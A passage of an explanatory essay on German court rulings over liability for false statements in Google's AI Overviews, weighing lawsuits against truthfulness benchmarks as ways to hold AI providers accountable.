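German courts require an ordinary search engine to act only after someone reports an obvious violation, because it only helps people find what others have written. The Munich court held that the claims in an overview were Google's own statements, because Google's system had written the text in its own words and the claims appeared in none of the linked pages. The court did not need to find that Google was at fault. It left open whether Google has to check an overview only after a complaint, since the publishers had complained. But it refused to limit Google's duty to obvious violations, because Google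 can compare an overview with its sources.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI answers blindly. The court replied that a publisher is liable for a front-page headline even if the article inside corrects it, and that an AI overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The court also saw a gap in the law, because the publishers could not sue the linked websites for claims they had never made, and the EU's AI Act would only have let the publishers complain to a regulator.

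The ruling is not settled law. Google is appealing, according to Nieuws.nl's *Google gaat in beroep tegen Duitse AI-aansprakelijkheid* (2026). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court reached nearly the opposite view in a trademark and unfair competition case. According to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the judges held that users understand AI summaries as drawn from other people's websites, and declined to attribute them to the search engine.

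Liability has advantages over a benchmark. The Munich judges considered the exact sentences that caused the harm, and the publishers, who knew the facts, had a strong incentive to supply evidence. Google could not have prepared for the case by training on a list of questions. The judgment also came about four months after the first overview, while Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada took fifteen months to resolve.

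But a lawsuit requires a victim who notices the falsehood and can afford a lawyer. The publishers had a reputation to protect and the means to sue. Someone who takes a slightly wrong dose of a drug may never connect the result with a chatbot's answer. Courts also deal with a handful of statements at a time, while The Decoder estimates that AI Overviews give millions of wrong answers every hour. Google had stopped showing the disputed texts before the judgment, but nothing prevented its system from generating similar ones.

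Liability can also give providers a reason to withhold true statements, just as a cap on errors can. Grünecker warns that treating every AI answer as the provider's own statement could encourage overly restrictive moderation. Suppose a true warning about a dishonest company earns Google $1, and a false one costs it $1,000 in legal expenses. Google would then profit on average only from warnings it is more than 99.9 per cent sure of. Users would lose many true warnings, especially about companies that are quick to sue.

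Developers could be subject to both a standard and liability, but a weak standard might make lawsuits harder to win. Where a claimant has to prove negligence, as Moffatt did, a developer could cite passing a truthfulness test as evidence that it took reasonable care. Passing would not have helped Google in the Munich case, where liability did not depend on fault.
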